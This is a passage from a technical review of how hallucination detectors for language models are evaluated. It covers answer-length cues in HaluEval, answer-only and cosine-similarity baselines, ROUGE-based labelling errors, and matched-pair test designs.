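Li and colleagues, by contrast, found that ChatGPT judged only 62.6% of the question-answering examples correctly, and they suggested that the wrong answers closely resembled the right ones except in a few key facts. Both results can hold, because a model that judges one answer at a time, with no training on HaluEval, has no data showing that long answers are usually wrong there. A classifier trained on thousands of HaluEval examples can learn this easily. High scores from trained detectors are therefore much weaker evidence than the low scores of untrained models might suggest.

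The residual-stream study kept twelve other benchmarks because the shortest-answer rule scored below chance on them, but a below-chance score doesn't rule out a length cue. On the science questions of OpenBookQA, the rule scored 3.8%, where chance is 25%. If the shortest option is almost never right, discarding it and guessing among the other three gives about 32%. However, the study counts ties as failures, so the low scores may partly reflect options of equal length. Reporting ties separately would show how much they lower the scores.

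### Counting words on HaluBench

HaluBench combines 14,900 answers from six sources, 10,000 of them from HaluEval. Volodichev and colleagues found that using the number of words in an answer to detect hallucinations gave an AUROC of 0.970 on the HaluEval part and 0.720 on the whole benchmark. In the HaluEval part, supported answers are mostly short names and hallucinated ones are mostly long sentences.

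Routine data cleaning can also affect this pattern. *How to Choose a Threshold for an Evaluation Metric* (2024) kept only HaluBench answers of at least three tokens, because its scoring methods assumed longer text. This left 9,616 of about 15,000 answers. The discarded answers were probably mostly supported, so removing them would have changed both the mix of labels and the strength of the length cue.

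Volodichev and colleagues removed the cue by keeping equally many supported and hallucinated HaluEval answers at every length. If 900 supported answers and 10 hallucinated ones have two words, for example, the filter keeps 10 of each. With $s_n$ supported and $h_n$ hallucinated answers of $n$ words, the largest number it can keep is

$$2\sum_n \min(s_n, h_n)$$

The filter kept 1,108 of the 10,000 answers. The two classes then had identical word counts, so the AUROC of length was exactly 0.500.

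The same sum gives the number of errors that the best rule based only on word count would make before filtering. At each length, the rule guesses the more common label, which is wrong for $\min(s_n, h_n)$ answers. If the filter kept as many answers as possible, the rule makes 554 errors in 10,000, so word count alone can label about 94.5% of these answers correctly, or perhaps slightly fewer on new data.

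The answers left after filtering are unusual for HaluEval, since they include its shorter hallucinated answers and its longer supported ones. Matching word counts also leaves other cues in place. To measure these, Volodichev and colleagues trained a classifier on word frequencies in the answer alone, giving less weight to words that appear in many answers. The table compares its AUROC with those of their detectors, which are small classifiers trained on signals from a language model that reads both the context and the answer. The simplest detectors use seven statistics of the model's attention weights, which determine how much it draws on each earlier token.

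| Test data | Word count | Word frequencies | Seven attention statistics | Best detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluBench, unfiltered | 0.727 | 0.842 | – | – |
| HaluBench, filtered | 0.580 | 0.663 | 0.627–0.660 | 0.881 |
| TRIVIA+ | 0.574 | 0.658 | 0.642–0.666 | 0.824 |
| RAGTruth, question answering | 0.702 | 0.726 | 0.838–0.856 | 0.880 |

On filtered HaluBench and TRIVIA+, the seven attention statistics do no better than word frequencies, so their scores there are not evidence that they reflect the context. The best detectors do much better than word frequencies on all three datasets. But word frequencies are a weak baseline, because a modern language model might recognise a false answer from general knowledge, without using the context. A stricter baseline would be the same detector trained on the same model's signals with the context removed.

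F1 scores on filtered HaluBench make the answer-only baselines look better than they are. Word count has an F1 of 0.631, compared with 0.791 for the best detector, but flagging every answer gives 0.623 because 409 of the 904 test answers are hallucinated.

The RAGTruth result has a different explanation from the HaluEval one. RAGTruth's errors come from models trying to answer, and the hallucinated answers still tend to be longer, as one would expect if each sentence carries some risk of an unsupported claim. If that risk is 5%, a two-sentence answer has about a 10% chance of containing one, and a ten-sentence answer about 40%. Length is then a proxy for hallucination, as similarity can be, but a detector still has to beat the length baseline to show that it checks anything.

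### Removing the reference from the input

In a more direct test, Chundru and Biswas reran their fine-tuned classifier after removing the background knowledge from every HaluEval test input, leaving the question and response.

| Task | F1 with context | F1 without context |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Summarization | 0.96 | 0.73 |
| Dialogue | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| All tasks | 0.91 | 0.82 |

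Chundru and Biswas conclude that the classifier "performs genuine entailment reasoning". For question answering, the result suggests the opposite, since removing the passage lowers the classifier's score by only 0.01. They suggest that hallucinated answers contain implausible names or numbers that the classifier can spot without the passage. Length is a simpler explanation. A rule that counts words can classify about 94.5% of HaluEval answers correctly, compared with 96.7% for the classifier when it has the passage.

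Summarization accounts for most of the overall drop. Without the source document, the classifier does only slightly better than the F1 of 0.67 that flagging everything gives on a balanced test set. Its verdicts on summaries therefore depend on the document, but it may not be checking whether the document supports the summary, because a detector that only thresholds the cosine between the two would also fail without the document. Removing the context can reveal a detector that ignores the reference, but it can't rule out one that only measures similarity.

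The size of the drop is also uncertain. The classifier had never seen an input without context during training, so some of the loss may come from the unfamiliar format. The usual procedure is to remove the context from the training data as well and train a new model (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019, *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*). A retrained classifier might learn cues in the summaries that the original didn't need, and score above 0.73.

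The starting figure for summaries also contains an error. Chundru and Biswas report an accuracy of 0.94 alongside the F1 of 0.96, but when half the summaries are supported and half are hallucinated, F1 can't exceed about 0.94 at that accuracy.

#### The SciFact test

Chundru and Biswas also ran the HaluEval-trained classifier on SciFact, a set of scientific claims paired with evidence from research abstracts. The AUROC fell from 0.977 to 0.515. The F1 of 0.517 and accuracy of 0.349 are exactly the scores for flagging all 106 test claims when 37 are false, so the F1 is not evidence of remaining ability. Because the test set is small, the AUROC has a standard error of about 0.06, and the classifier may still have a weak ability to rank claims.

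They attribute the failure to technical vocabulary and the cautious style of scientific writing. A classifier that had learned HaluEval's length cue would fail in the same way, because a scientific claim is a full sentence, like most of HaluEval's hallucinated answers. There is some evidence for their explanation, since the material is evidently hard for a general-purpose model with so little training data. The same kind of model trained directly on 484 SciFact examples reached only 0.582, while a model pre-trained on biomedical text reached 0.808.

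A test on everyday claims could separate the two explanations. VitaminC, which pairs claims with evidence, would be a reasonable choice because the shortest-answer rule scores 23.2% there, close to the 25% expected by chance. If the classifier also failed on VitaminC, technical vocabulary could not be the reason.

### Limits of answer-only baselines

A strong answer-only baseline shows that a detector could ignore the reference, but not that it does. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this on SNLI, where their full model was 91% accurate and a hypothesis-only model 70%. They mostly wanted examples whose label could be predicted from the hypothesis alone, so they selected ones that either the hypothesis-only model or a simple word-based model had labelled correctly. They then rewrote the premise to change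 the correct label and left the hypothesis unchanged.

A model that ignored the premise would have kept its old answers and got almost all the edited examples wrong. The full model got 76% to 90% right for five of the six kinds of label change, and 42% for the sixth, neutral to entailment. So the model had learned to use the premise even though it could often have answered correctly without it.

The same edit works for hallucination detectors. In the lighthouse passage, changing "1902" to "1882" makes "In 1890 the lamp burned paraffin" a supported answer, so a working detector should reverse its prediction. Unlike removing the context, this edit keeps the input in its normal form. But the SNLI result may not carry over to HaluEval. The hypothesis-only model misclassified 30% of SNLI, so the full model had a lot of room to improve by using the premise. Word count alone misclassifies only about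 5.5% of the HaluEval answers, which leaves a detector much less room to improve by using the passage.

A weak answer-only baseline doesn't prove that a dataset is sound, either. Feng and colleagues built a version of SNLI with one code word in each premise and another in each hypothesis. The pair of code words determined the label, but neither word alone predicted it, so a model that saw the full input could get every label right using a pattern that no model limited to half the input could exploit. They found a milder case in the original SNLI, where adding only the last noun of the premise raised a hypothesis-only classifier's accuracy from 70.1% to 74.6%.

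An answer-only baseline can't measure similarity, because computing it takes both texts. Suppose a test set pairs every document once with its own answer and once with an answer to another question, so that each answer appears once as supported and once as hallucinated. No answer-only baseline can beat chance on this set, but the cosine similarity between answer and document would still separate the classes easily. Sinha's swapped-answer set has much the same design. A sound test of a detector therefore needs both an answer-only baseline and a cosine baseline.

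An answer-only baseline can also score poorly because it wasn't properly trained. *SEA-NLI* (2026), an inference dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, reports F1 scores of 21% to 29% for language models that saw only the hypothesis. Random guessing would give 33.3%, and the paper concludes that the dataset is robust against simple cues. But "neutral" is a reasonable answer when there is no premise, and a model that always gave it would get an average F1 of about 17% over three equally common classes. If the models were prompted but not trained on hypotheses, the low scores may only reflect a tendency to answer "neutral", and would then be weak evidence about what a trained classifier could learn.

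### How length can drive cosine similarity

Length and similarity are not independent cues. Many encoders produce a text's embedding by averaging one vector per token. As a rough model, suppose each token's vector is the sum of a topic vector of length 1, which all the tokens share, and random noise of length $\sigma$, which differs from token to token. Averaging $n$ tokens preserves the topic and cancels part of the noise, so the cosine with the topic is about

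$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2/n}}$$

With $\sigma = 3$, this is 0.43 for two tokens and 0.76 for twelve. Longer texts get closer to the topic whether or not their claims are true. Real encoders are more complicated because they mix information between tokens before averaging. But full-sentence answers also tend to repeat words from the question, which should raise the cosine too.

HaluEval's hallucinated answers should therefore be closer to the question than its short correct answers are, which is a reason to trust Marin's 2025 result over the opposite result in the 2026 paper.

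Comparing only responses of equal length can show whether length explains a cosine score's AUROC. Suppose short responses always have a cosine of 0.4 with the reference and long ones always have 0.7. Suppose also that 90% of supported responses are short and 90% of hallucinated ones are long. Treating a high cosine as the sign of hallucination then gives an AUROC of 0.90. Among responses of equal length, every cosine is the same and the AUROC is 0.5, so length explains the whole result.

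Another check changes the length of a response but keeps the facts the same. For example, "Whale oil" and "In 1890 the lamp burned whale oil" give the same correct answer. If cosine similarity differs about as much between such pairs as it does between supported and hallucinated responses, length and phrasing could explain the difference between the classes. Both checks work equally well for a learned detector's scores. The 1,108 length-balanced HaluEval answers would be convenient for running the first check on both the detector and the cosine baseline.

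### When similarity decides the labels

Everything so far assumes that the labels are right. In many question-answering experiments, a program assigns them by comparing each response with a gold answer. If it labels a response as hallucinated whenever the cosine similarity between the two embeddings falls below a cut-off, that similarity has an AUROC of 1 by definition. A detector that checked facts would score lower, because it would disagree with the labels whenever a correct answer was worded differently enough to fall below the cut-off.

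Word overlap causes similar trouble. ROUGE-L, a common choice, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts. It then combines the shares of the response and of the gold answer that this sequence covers. For a response of $n$ words that contains a gold answer of $g$ words in full, the score is

$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2g}{n+g}$$

A common rule is to call a response hallucinated if its score is below 0.3. With a one-word gold answer, every response of six or more words then counts as hallucinated, even if it is correct. *The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a twelve-word sentence that correctly dates *Pride and Prejudice* to 1813 but scores 0.15 because the gold answer is just "1813". The rule can also pass a wrong answer, such as "23 episodes", which scores 0.5 against a gold answer of "24 episodes".

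Janiak and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to relabel the answers of two language models as correct or hallucinated. Relabelling had the largest effect for the model Mistral on NQ-Open, a set of real search queries, when the prompt contained no example answers. ROUGE labelled 7.8% of Mistral's answers correct, while GPT-4o-mini labelled 39.0% correct. This means that at least a third of the answers ROUGE labelled hallucinated were correct by GPT-4o-mini's labels. The table lists AUROCs for this case under both sets of labels. Most of these detectors estimate how unsure the model is about its answer and don't use a reference, but the labelling problem would be the same for detectors that do.

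| Detector | ROUGE labels | Judge labels |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 0.934 | 0.634 |
| eRank (spread of the model's internal vectors) | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| Eigenscore (variation in internal vectors across answers) | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity (how improbable the model found its answer) | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |

Answer length is the best of these detectors and semantic entropy the worst under ROUGE labels, but semantic entropy is the best under the judge's labels.

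The paper's headline figure is a drop of up to 45.9%, for perplexity, whose score falls from 0.852 to 0.584. That percentage is relative to the lower score. Relative to the original score, the drop is 31.5%. Neither percentage conveys the damage very well, because perplexity loses about three-quarters of its advantage over chance.

The drop is far from universal. For the other model, Llama 3.1, perplexity's average score across three datasets was 0.715 under ROUGE and 0.725 under the judge. Adding five short example answers to the prompt also narrowed most of the gaps for both models, probably because the models then gave shorter answers. We would expect this if ROUGE's bias against long answers caused much of the problem.

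#### How reliable is the judge?

To validate the judge, three annotators checked 200 of Mistral's answers. Against their labels, the judge had a precision of 0.74 and ROUGE had 0.40, while both had a recall of 0.96. ROUGE therefore caught nearly all the hallucinated answers but also flagged many correct ones. One passage of the paper says the opposite, that ROUGE has high precision and misses many hallucinations, but the abstract matches these numbers.

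The sample is a bigger concern, because the paper describes it as a set of cases where ROUGE and the judge disagreed. If they had disagreed on every answer, exactly one of them would have caught each hallucination, and their recalls would add up to 1. They add up to 1.91, so the sample must contain many cases of agreement. Without knowing the mix, it is hard to tell how accurate either method is on ordinary answers. The judge's precision also implies that annotators rejected about a quarter of its flags, so its labels are better than ROUGE's but still noisy. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared hallucination metrics across 37 language models and reached a similar view. Many of the metrics disagreed with human judgments, and GPT-4 did best overall.

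Replacing word overlap with embeddings doesn't solve the problem. Janiak and colleagues also tried BERTScore, which compares the two texts by matching similar token embeddings. Without example answers in the prompt, its AUROC for predicting the judge's labels was 0.77 for Llama and 0.73 for Mistral, compared with 0.88 and 0.83 for ROUGE. The labels used by Salehmohamed and colleagues carry a similar risk. They come from a cut-off of 0.72 on cosine similarity to the gold answer, so training a probe on them partly trains it to predict that similarity.

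#### Length under better labels

Answer length still predicts hallucination to some extent after the change of labels. With example answers in the prompt and the judge's labels, the average length of several sampled answers had a mean AUROC of 0.72 for Llama and 0.71 for Mistral. Semantic entropy reached 0.77 and 0.73, and Eigenscore reached 0.75 and 0.69. Eigenscore's scores correlated with length at 0.83 and 0.89, so it may measure little besides length. Janiak and colleagues suggest that hallucinated answers are longer because a model that starts with an error tends to elaborate on it.

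Refusals may account for part of this. The judge's labels count them as hallucinations, and a refusal is usually longer than a two-word answer. Llama refused 692 of the 3,610 NQ-Open questions in this setting, which is about 27% of its answers labelled hallucinated. Mistral refused only 117, and the length of a single answer still had an AUROC of 0.66 on its NQ-Open answers. Refusals are unlikely to be the whole explanation, but excluding them would give a cleaner estimate of how well length predicts wrong answers.

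## Matched pairs that hold wording and length fixed

Baselines measure how well length or similarity alone identifies hallucinations on an existing test set. Researchers can also build a test set from matched pairs, so that such a cue can't help. Each pair has a supported and a hallucinated response that are alike in length, wording or similarity to the reference. The lighthouse answers "In 1890 the lamp burned whale oil" and "In 1890 the lamp burned paraffin" are nearly matched, since they differ in only one fact and one is a word longer. If a detector ranks many such pairs correctly, the matched cue can't be the reason.

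The usual argument for this design is that encoders put two such answers very close together because of how they learn.

### How encoders learn similarity

Most sentence encoders learn by contrastive training. Each example has an anchor $x$ and a positive $x^+$, such as a paraphrase of the anchor, and the other texts in the batch usually serve as negatives. In the standard form, which *Contrastive Learning of Sentence Embeddings from Scratch* (2023) sets out, the encoder minimises

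$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\frac{e^{s(x,x^+)/\tau}}{\sum_{y} e^{s(x,y)/\tau}}$$

where $s$ is usually cosine similarity, the sum runs over the positive and all the negatives, and $\tau$ is a small constant called the temperature. The loss is close to zero once the positive is much nearer to the anchor than any negative is.

Suppose $\tau$ is 0.05, the positive has a cosine of 0.80 with the anchor, and 63 negatives on unrelated subjects have cosines of 0.20. The loss is then about 0.0004, which leaves training almost nothing to correct. If the batch also contains a text with one wrong fact and a cosine of 0.85, the loss rises to 1.31. Contrastive training therefore pushes an encoder strongly to separate right facts from wrong ones only if the negatives include texts that get the facts wrong, and such texts are rare among random negatives.

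Marín's argument builds on *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere* (Wang and Isola, 2020), which describes contrastive training as pulling positive pairs together (alignment) and spreading embeddings over the sphere (uniformity). Neither goal involves truth, so Marín expects "Canberra" and "Sydney" to have similar embeddings.

However, the argument is weaker for encoders trained on harder negatives, such as Hoche and colleagues' encoder. *SimCSE* (Gao, Yao and Chen, 2021) added sentences that contradict the anchor as negatives, which raised its score on a sentence-similarity test from 84.9 to 86.2.

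### Negation, numbers and roles

Small edits that reverse a sentence's meaning often barely change its embedding. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two edits to a long sentence about research grants that "may be available". Negating the sentence gave a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the original, higher than the 0.96 from changing the phrase to "may very well be available". In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) found a cosine similarity of 0.96 between an instruction to withhold a study drug from certain patients and one to administer it. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) calls this weakness "negation blindness".

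Antonyms also have similar word vectors. *Detecting LLM Hallucinations via Embedding Cluster Geometry* (Korun, 2026) reports cosine similarities of 0.65 to 0.75 between antonyms in the same cluster and 0.40 to 0.50 between those in different clusters. The clustering produces part of that gap because it groups words by similarity.

*Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested numbers with 1,000 questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?", each with two answers that differed only in the number. On average, thirteen encoders embedded the right answer closer to the question 54% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. This task is harder than checking a number against a reference, because the encoder has to represent that 20 is more than 15, while checking against a reference only requires detecting that two numbers differ.

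Swapped roles are the extreme case for simple encoders, because an encoder that averages fixed word vectors gives identical embeddings to sentences with the same words, such as "The lawyer saved the author" and "The author saved the lawyer." Modern encoders read words in context and can, in principle, tell the two apart. *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (2025) describes a good test that compares a sentence with its role-swapped version and with a passive version that keeps the roles. An encoder that represents roles should place the passive version closer to the original.

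### How the choice of pairs decides the result

Published tests of cosine similarity on altered facts reach opposite results, mainly because they pair different kinds of text.

Adeola (2026), in *Focus On Facts*, had a language model write two versions of each of about 83,000 texts. One kept the facts but averaged about five times the length, and the other was a near-copy with one fact changed. Banerjee and Usbeck (2026), in *MOLDCAST*, took sentence pairs from before and after a factual edit on Wikipedia and paraphrased each sentence by translating it into German and back. They checked which sentence of the pair was closer to each paraphrase.

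Frias compared an unmatched arrangement with a matched one. In the unmatched arrangement, texts that reversed the original's meaning shared most of its words, while texts that kept the meaning shared few. In the matched arrangement, both kinds of text came in versions with high and low word overlap.

| Test | Text that keeps the meaning | Text that changes it | How well cosine favours the first |
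|---|---|---|---|
| Adeola | Long rewrite | Near-copy | Right in 0.42% of cases |
| Frias, unmatched | Few shared words | Many shared words | AUROC 0.00–0.04 |
| Frias, matched | Few or many shared words | Few or many shared words | AUROC 0.44–0.815 |
| Banerjee and Usbeck | Sentence before (or after) the edit | Its near-identical twin | Right in 98.8% of cases |

Banerjee and Usbeck present their result as a failure because their task is to find contradictions, and cosine similarity ranked the contradicting sentence first for only 1.2% of queries. For hallucination detection, the same ranking is almost perfect. Embeddings evidently change when only a fact changes, but heavy rewording moves them further. So the first and last rows mostly measure how wording was paired with meaning in the data.

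The matched comparison is the fairest of the four, though it has only ten pairs for each combination of meaning and overlap in each of two tasks. When reversals and paraphrases both shared about 72% of their words with the original, the two strongest of nine encoder set-ups separated them with AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.90. The claim that embeddings can't separate such texts is therefore probably false for good encoders. However, no single cut-off worked well for both high-overlap and low-overlap texts, because the best cosine cut-offs for the two differed by 0.11 to 0.56.

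Training on such pairs helps only partly. After Adeola retrained the encoder with the altered near-copies as negatives, it ranked the faithful rewrite first in 29% of test cases. The average gap turned slightly positive, at 0.033, even though most cases were still wrong. The retrained encoder also got worse at telling entailed sentences from contradictory ones on SNLI, where a simple classifier's accuracy fell from 87% to 70%. Adeola attributes this drop to the encoder having learned to penalise omissions, although a sentence that leaves out details can still follow from the original. For the same reason, the encoder would probably be a poor detector for short answers drawn from long passages.

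### Marín's three types of error

Marín sorts hallucinations by where their embeddings lie and makes a prediction for each type:

- Unfaithfulness. The response neglects the context and stays closer to the question. The Semantic Grounding Index should be below 1.
- Confabulation. The response invents an institution, a mechanism or a meaning for a technical term, which takes it outside the region where suitable answers to the question lie. The Directional Grounding Index should be unusually low.
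- Factual error within the frame. The response shares its vocabulary, entities and sentence structure with a correct answer, like "Sydney" for "Canberra". The angles between question and response should not separate it from the correct answer.

Marín states that nobody has proved the third prediction for contrastive encoders in general, and Frias's results make a general proof look unlikely. The prediction also concerns only the question and the response. A detector given just these two texts could reject "Sydney" only if the embedding encoded which city is Australia's capital. A detector that also has a reference naming Canberra only needs to detect that the response doesn't match it.

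It is also easy to assign the types after seeing the scores. On the WikiBio biographies, the Directional Grounding Index had an AUROC 0.131 lower than an entailment model's, which Marín attributes to a mixture of confabulations and within-frame errors. That may be right, but the result would test this explanation only if annotators had sorted the errors by type before anyone computed the scores.

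### The 212 matched questions

Marín also collected 212 questions in nine subjects, including programming, medicine and law. The correct answers came from authoritative sources, and one non-expert wrote the wrong answers from memory. The protocol kept each wrong answer within 20% of the correct answer's length. Wrong answers averaged 57.3 words and correct ones 55.6.

The test counts how often the correct answer has a higher cosine similarity to the question than the matched wrong answer does, so guessing gives 50%. For comparison, Marín ran it on wrong answers that Claude, Anthropic's language model, wrote to the same questions, and on 500 pairs from HaluEval. The figures in brackets are the average cosine similarities between the correct and wrong answers.

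| Encoder | Human-written errors | Claude's errors | HaluEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | 69.3% (0.72) | 72.6% (0.86) | 95.4% (0.11) |
| MPNet | 78.3% (0.77) | 75.9% (0.89) | 97.2% (0.10) |
| BGE-small | 71.7% (0.85) | 73.1% (0.92) | 96.6% (0.45) |
| GTE-small | 69.3% (0.92) | 73.6% (0.96) | 88.4% (0.78) |

Marín concludes that high scores on HaluEval mostly come from traces left in the text by the instruction to write something false. The column for Claude's errors is evidence against this, because Claude was also told to write false answers and its errors were about as hard to detect as the human ones. The length mismatch in HaluEval is a more likely cause. The HaluEval column is also uncertain because Marín's 2025 paper reports a result in the opposite direction on the same benchmark.

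Even on the matched pairs, cosine similarity is clearly better than guessing. Claude's errors were closer to the correct answers than the human errors were, but they were no harder to detect. A paired test depends on whether the correct answer is consistently nearer to the question, however small the difference.

#### Template-like and declarative subjects

Marín expected errors to be hardest to detect in subjects where answers follow a fixed template. For example, a wrong explanation of a database command can use the same clauses as a right one. Detection was 56.9% for template-like subjects and 87.8% for declarative subjects, which concern how the world works.

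These percentages fit a split between the 65 programming questions (37 detected) and the 147 others (129 detected). Together they give 166 of 212, or 78.3%, which is MPNet's overall rate. If that is the split, a simpler possible explanation for the result is that a general-purpose encoder represents programming text poorly. The split would also be a problem for another part of Marín's account, in which errors in finance and law should be hard to detect because they keep the specialist vocabulary. Those 51 questions would belong to the easy group, where only 18 questions went undetected, so at least 33 of the 51, or 65%, would have been detected.

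#### Limits of the paired test

An entailment model picked the correct answer in 57.5% of the human-written pairs. It was given only the question and the answer, and a question doesn't normally entail its answer, so this is little evidence of how well entailment models perform when they are given a passage.

The dataset is only in English, and one person wrote all the wrong answers. The correct answers come from other sources, so a trained classifier could learn that writer's style. Lengths are matched only to within 20%, so length could also remain a small cue if the wrong answer were nearly always a word or two longer. Reporting how often the longer answer is wrong would show whether this happens.

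The more serious limit is that a deployed detector has only one response, with no correct twin to compare it with. With MPNet, correct answers had a cosine with the question that was 0.049 higher on average. If cosines within each class were normally distributed across questions with a standard deviation of 0.1, the AUROC over all responses would be about 0.64, although the paired test gives 78%. The entailment model also did slightly worse without pairing, with an AUROC of 0.536.

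### TruthfulQA and the question of style

Marín treats TruthfulQA as the main test of the third prediction because its false answers repeat common misconceptions in wording similar to that of the true answers. Each of its 817 questions has one true and one false answer.

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Entailment model | 0.311 |
| Cosine with the question | 0.365 |
| Directional Grounding Index, on held-out questions | 0.535 |
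| Logistic regression on the embeddings | 0.731 |

Only the Directional Grounding Index matches the prediction. Cosine similarity scores well below 0.5 (95% confidence interval 0.340 to 0.392), so it separates the classes, but in reverse. The logistic regression separates them even better. Marín attributes the regression's score to writing style, since true answers in TruthfulQA tend to be longer and more hedged, and false ones shorter and more direct.

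That explanation is plausible but not established. A classifier that can use every dimension of an embedding could easily pick up hedging. But the paper reports no classifier trained on length alone and no test on true and false answers in the same style, so it is unclear how much of the 0.731 AUROC comes from style. The regression might also have learned something about content, for instance that answers denying a dramatic effect are usually true. To find out, one could rewrite all the answers as plain sentences of similar length and retrain the regression. If the AUROC fell to about 0.5, Marín would be right, but if it stayed near 0.7, the result would count against the third prediction.

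TruthfulQA is also a poor matched test if its true and false answers differ this much in style, because matched pairs are supposed to remove such differences.

### Minimal edits

A more direct way to match wording is to change one fact and leave the rest alone. VitaminC does this with real Wikipedia revisions, in which an edit to the evidence changes whether it supports a claim. Banerjee and Usbeck use two versions of a passage and a paraphrase of each. Each passage supports its own paraphrase and contradicts the other, so an answer-only baseline, which sees just the paraphrase, cannot beat chance.

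The kind of edit matters for interpreting the results. In the paper's test set, 61% of the queries involve a changed number, 21% a changed name and only 1% a negation. The paper's trained model seems to have learned to match numbers by their form, because it did not treat 6 and 90 as more contradictory than 6 and 7. A detector could do well on this data by matching numbers the same way, which takes more than a similarity threshold but much less than general fact-checking.

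FACTOR tests factual completion by offering one correct continuation and one or more incorrect ones. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* used FACTOR and VitaminC to test a detector trained only on reasoning questions, so the detector couldn't have learned either dataset's quirks. The detector beat the others in the comparison, but those were also classifiers on a model's internal states. A cosine baseline would have shown whether embedding similarity could do as well.

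Automatic edits have practical problems:

- Some texts have nothing to edit. In *In RAG We Trust?* (2026), a program swaps names and numbers or inserts negations, but many passages contain no suitable name or number. The researchers therefore record how many edits actually took place.
- Some edits don't change the truth. Swapping the two countries in "France shares a border with Spain" leaves it true, so *XQDT* (2026) excludes symmetric relations of this kind.
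- Language models can leave traces when they write the edits. On two sets of contradictions by GPT-4, Banerjee and Usbeck's method kept 79% and 95% of its gain over cosine after they replaced every query's learned representation with an average one. It was recognising what a generated contradiction looks like.

*ReFACT* (2025) pairs science answers with versions that have one altered sentence, and models must choose the correct answer from the two. Results on pairs like these are more informative alongside results on single answers, since judging one answer at a time is closer to how people use detectors.

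### Sampling within bands of similarity

Researchers can also match an existing dataset on similarity itself. They compute each response's cosine similarity to the reference, divide the range into narrow bands, and keep equal numbers of supported and hallucinated responses in each. Within a band from 0.80 to 0.82, for example, a cosine cut-off can barely separate the two groups. Researchers can check the matching by confirming that the cosine baseline's AUROC is close to 0.5.

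The similarity bands have to apply to both classes. *Do General NLP Embeddings Capture Ontological Reasoning?* (2026) moved its hardest examples, those whose wrong sentence had a similarity above 90 (presumably out of 100) to the anchor, into a separate test set. The paper argues that word overlap can't solve its examples, because the hard wrong sentences share more words with the anchor than the right ones do. But a model trained on such data could learn to label the sentence with more overlap as wrong.

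Even two-sided bands can create a new cue. A hallucinated response that copies the reference with one word changed and a supported response that paraphrases it might both have a cosine of 0.95, but the copy shares far more words with the reference. A detector could then separate the classes by treating high word overlap as a sign of hallucination. Matching on word overlap as well as cosine, as far as the data allow, would avoid this. As with a cosine baseline, the cosine should come from the encoder that supplies the detector's input.

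### MedHallu's difficulty levels

*MedHallu* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) pairs each of 10,000 medical questions with a correct answer and a hallucinated one. Three language models had to choose the more accurate of the two answers without seeing the source. A hallucination is graded hard if it fooled all three models, medium if it fooled two and easy if it fooled one, so the grades don't measure how close it is to the true answer.

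If no candidate passed the checks after repeated attempts, the procedure kept the one with the highest cosine similarity to the true answer and labelled it easy. So the easy group includes answers chosen for their similarity to the true answer.

The researchers looked for a link with similarity only afterwards. They generated 50 wrong answers per question and clustered them by meaning. Clusters that fooled the models had a mean cosine similarity of 0.715 to the true answer, compared with 0.696 for the others. The difference, though statistically significant (p = 0.004), is far too small for the grades to stand in for levels of similarity.

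MedHallu keeps hallucinated answers within 10% of the correct answer's length. But 76% of its hallucinations belong to a category it defines as misunderstanding the question and giving an irrelevant answer. Embedding similarity might detect many of these, so a detector tested on MedHallu still needs a cosine baseline.

The grades are more useful for testing whether a detector uses the reference. Without the source, the general-purpose models (excluding GPT-4o) had an average F1 of 0.674 on easy cases and 0.412 on hard ones. With it, they averaged 0.864 and 0.716, so the source helped more on hard cases than on easy ones. Some of the gap between easy and hard cases comes from the grading itself, because the three models that set the grades are among those tested.

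### What matching costs

Matching reduces the amount of data. When Volodichev and colleagues balanced HaluEval by length, 1,108 of 10,000 answers remained. With equal classes, this raises the standard error of a chance-level AUROC from about 0.006 to 0.017, so a detector has to beat a baseline by about three times as much for the difference to be convincing. Frias's groups of ten give a standard error of about 0.13 for a single comparison.

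The remaining examples also differ from the text a detector is used on. People naturally reverse an instruction by changing a word or two, but they often restate it in quite different words. In Frias's material, natural reversals shared about 72% of their words with the original, and full rewordings shared about 6%. An encoder that separates reversals from rewordings on matched pairs can therefore still fail on ordinary text. But if most hallucinations are off-topic, cosine similarity may work well in practice despite failing on matched pairs.

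Correcting for the difference is hard because the difference varies between sources. Frias fitted a rule that used both cosine similarity and word overlap. Its balanced accuracy was 0.750 on one set of edited instructions but 0.533 on another set from a separate writing session. Matched pairs can show whether a detector uses more than the matched cues, but its error rate in use has to be measured on ordinary responses.

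## Graph-based detectors and tests of whether they use structure

A single cosine compares two texts as wholes, so it is a poor guide to whether an answer pairs facts correctly, such as the year and the fuel in "In 1890 the lamp burned paraffin", the wrong answer to the lighthouse question.

A meaning graph can record such connections. Each concept is a node, and edges link a verb to the things involved in it. The passage's graph links "burn" to "whale oil" and "change" to "paraffin", while the wrong answer's graph links "burn" to "paraffin". Both words appear in the passage's graph, but no edge connects them there. A detector that compared edges could catch this error. It might also flag "In 1910 the lamp burned paraffin", which the passage only implies.

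Researchers have built several graph-based detectors, most of which use a graph neural network (GNN). A GNN updates each node's vector from its neighbours' vectors, a step called message passing. It is hard to tell whether these detectors use the graph's structure, partly because the edges often come from cosine similarity.

### How CalamrFlow works

Landes and colleagues' detector, CalamrFlow, first parses each sentence of the reference and the response into an abstract meaning representation, a graph of concepts and the roles that connect them. It then joins each text's sentence graphs into one document graph.

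A sentence node's embedding comes from the encoder Sentence-BERT (SBERT). A concept node's embedding is the sum of the vectors for the words that express it plus, if the concept is a verb, the vectors for its roles and for the concepts that fill them. The method then adds weighted embeddings of nearby nodes, so a match also depends on a concept's surroundings.

Next, CalamrFlow aligns the two graphs. For a reference node and a response node, it raises their cosine similarity to a power chosen for the node type. The result, $c$, determines the capacity of a possible alignment edge between them:

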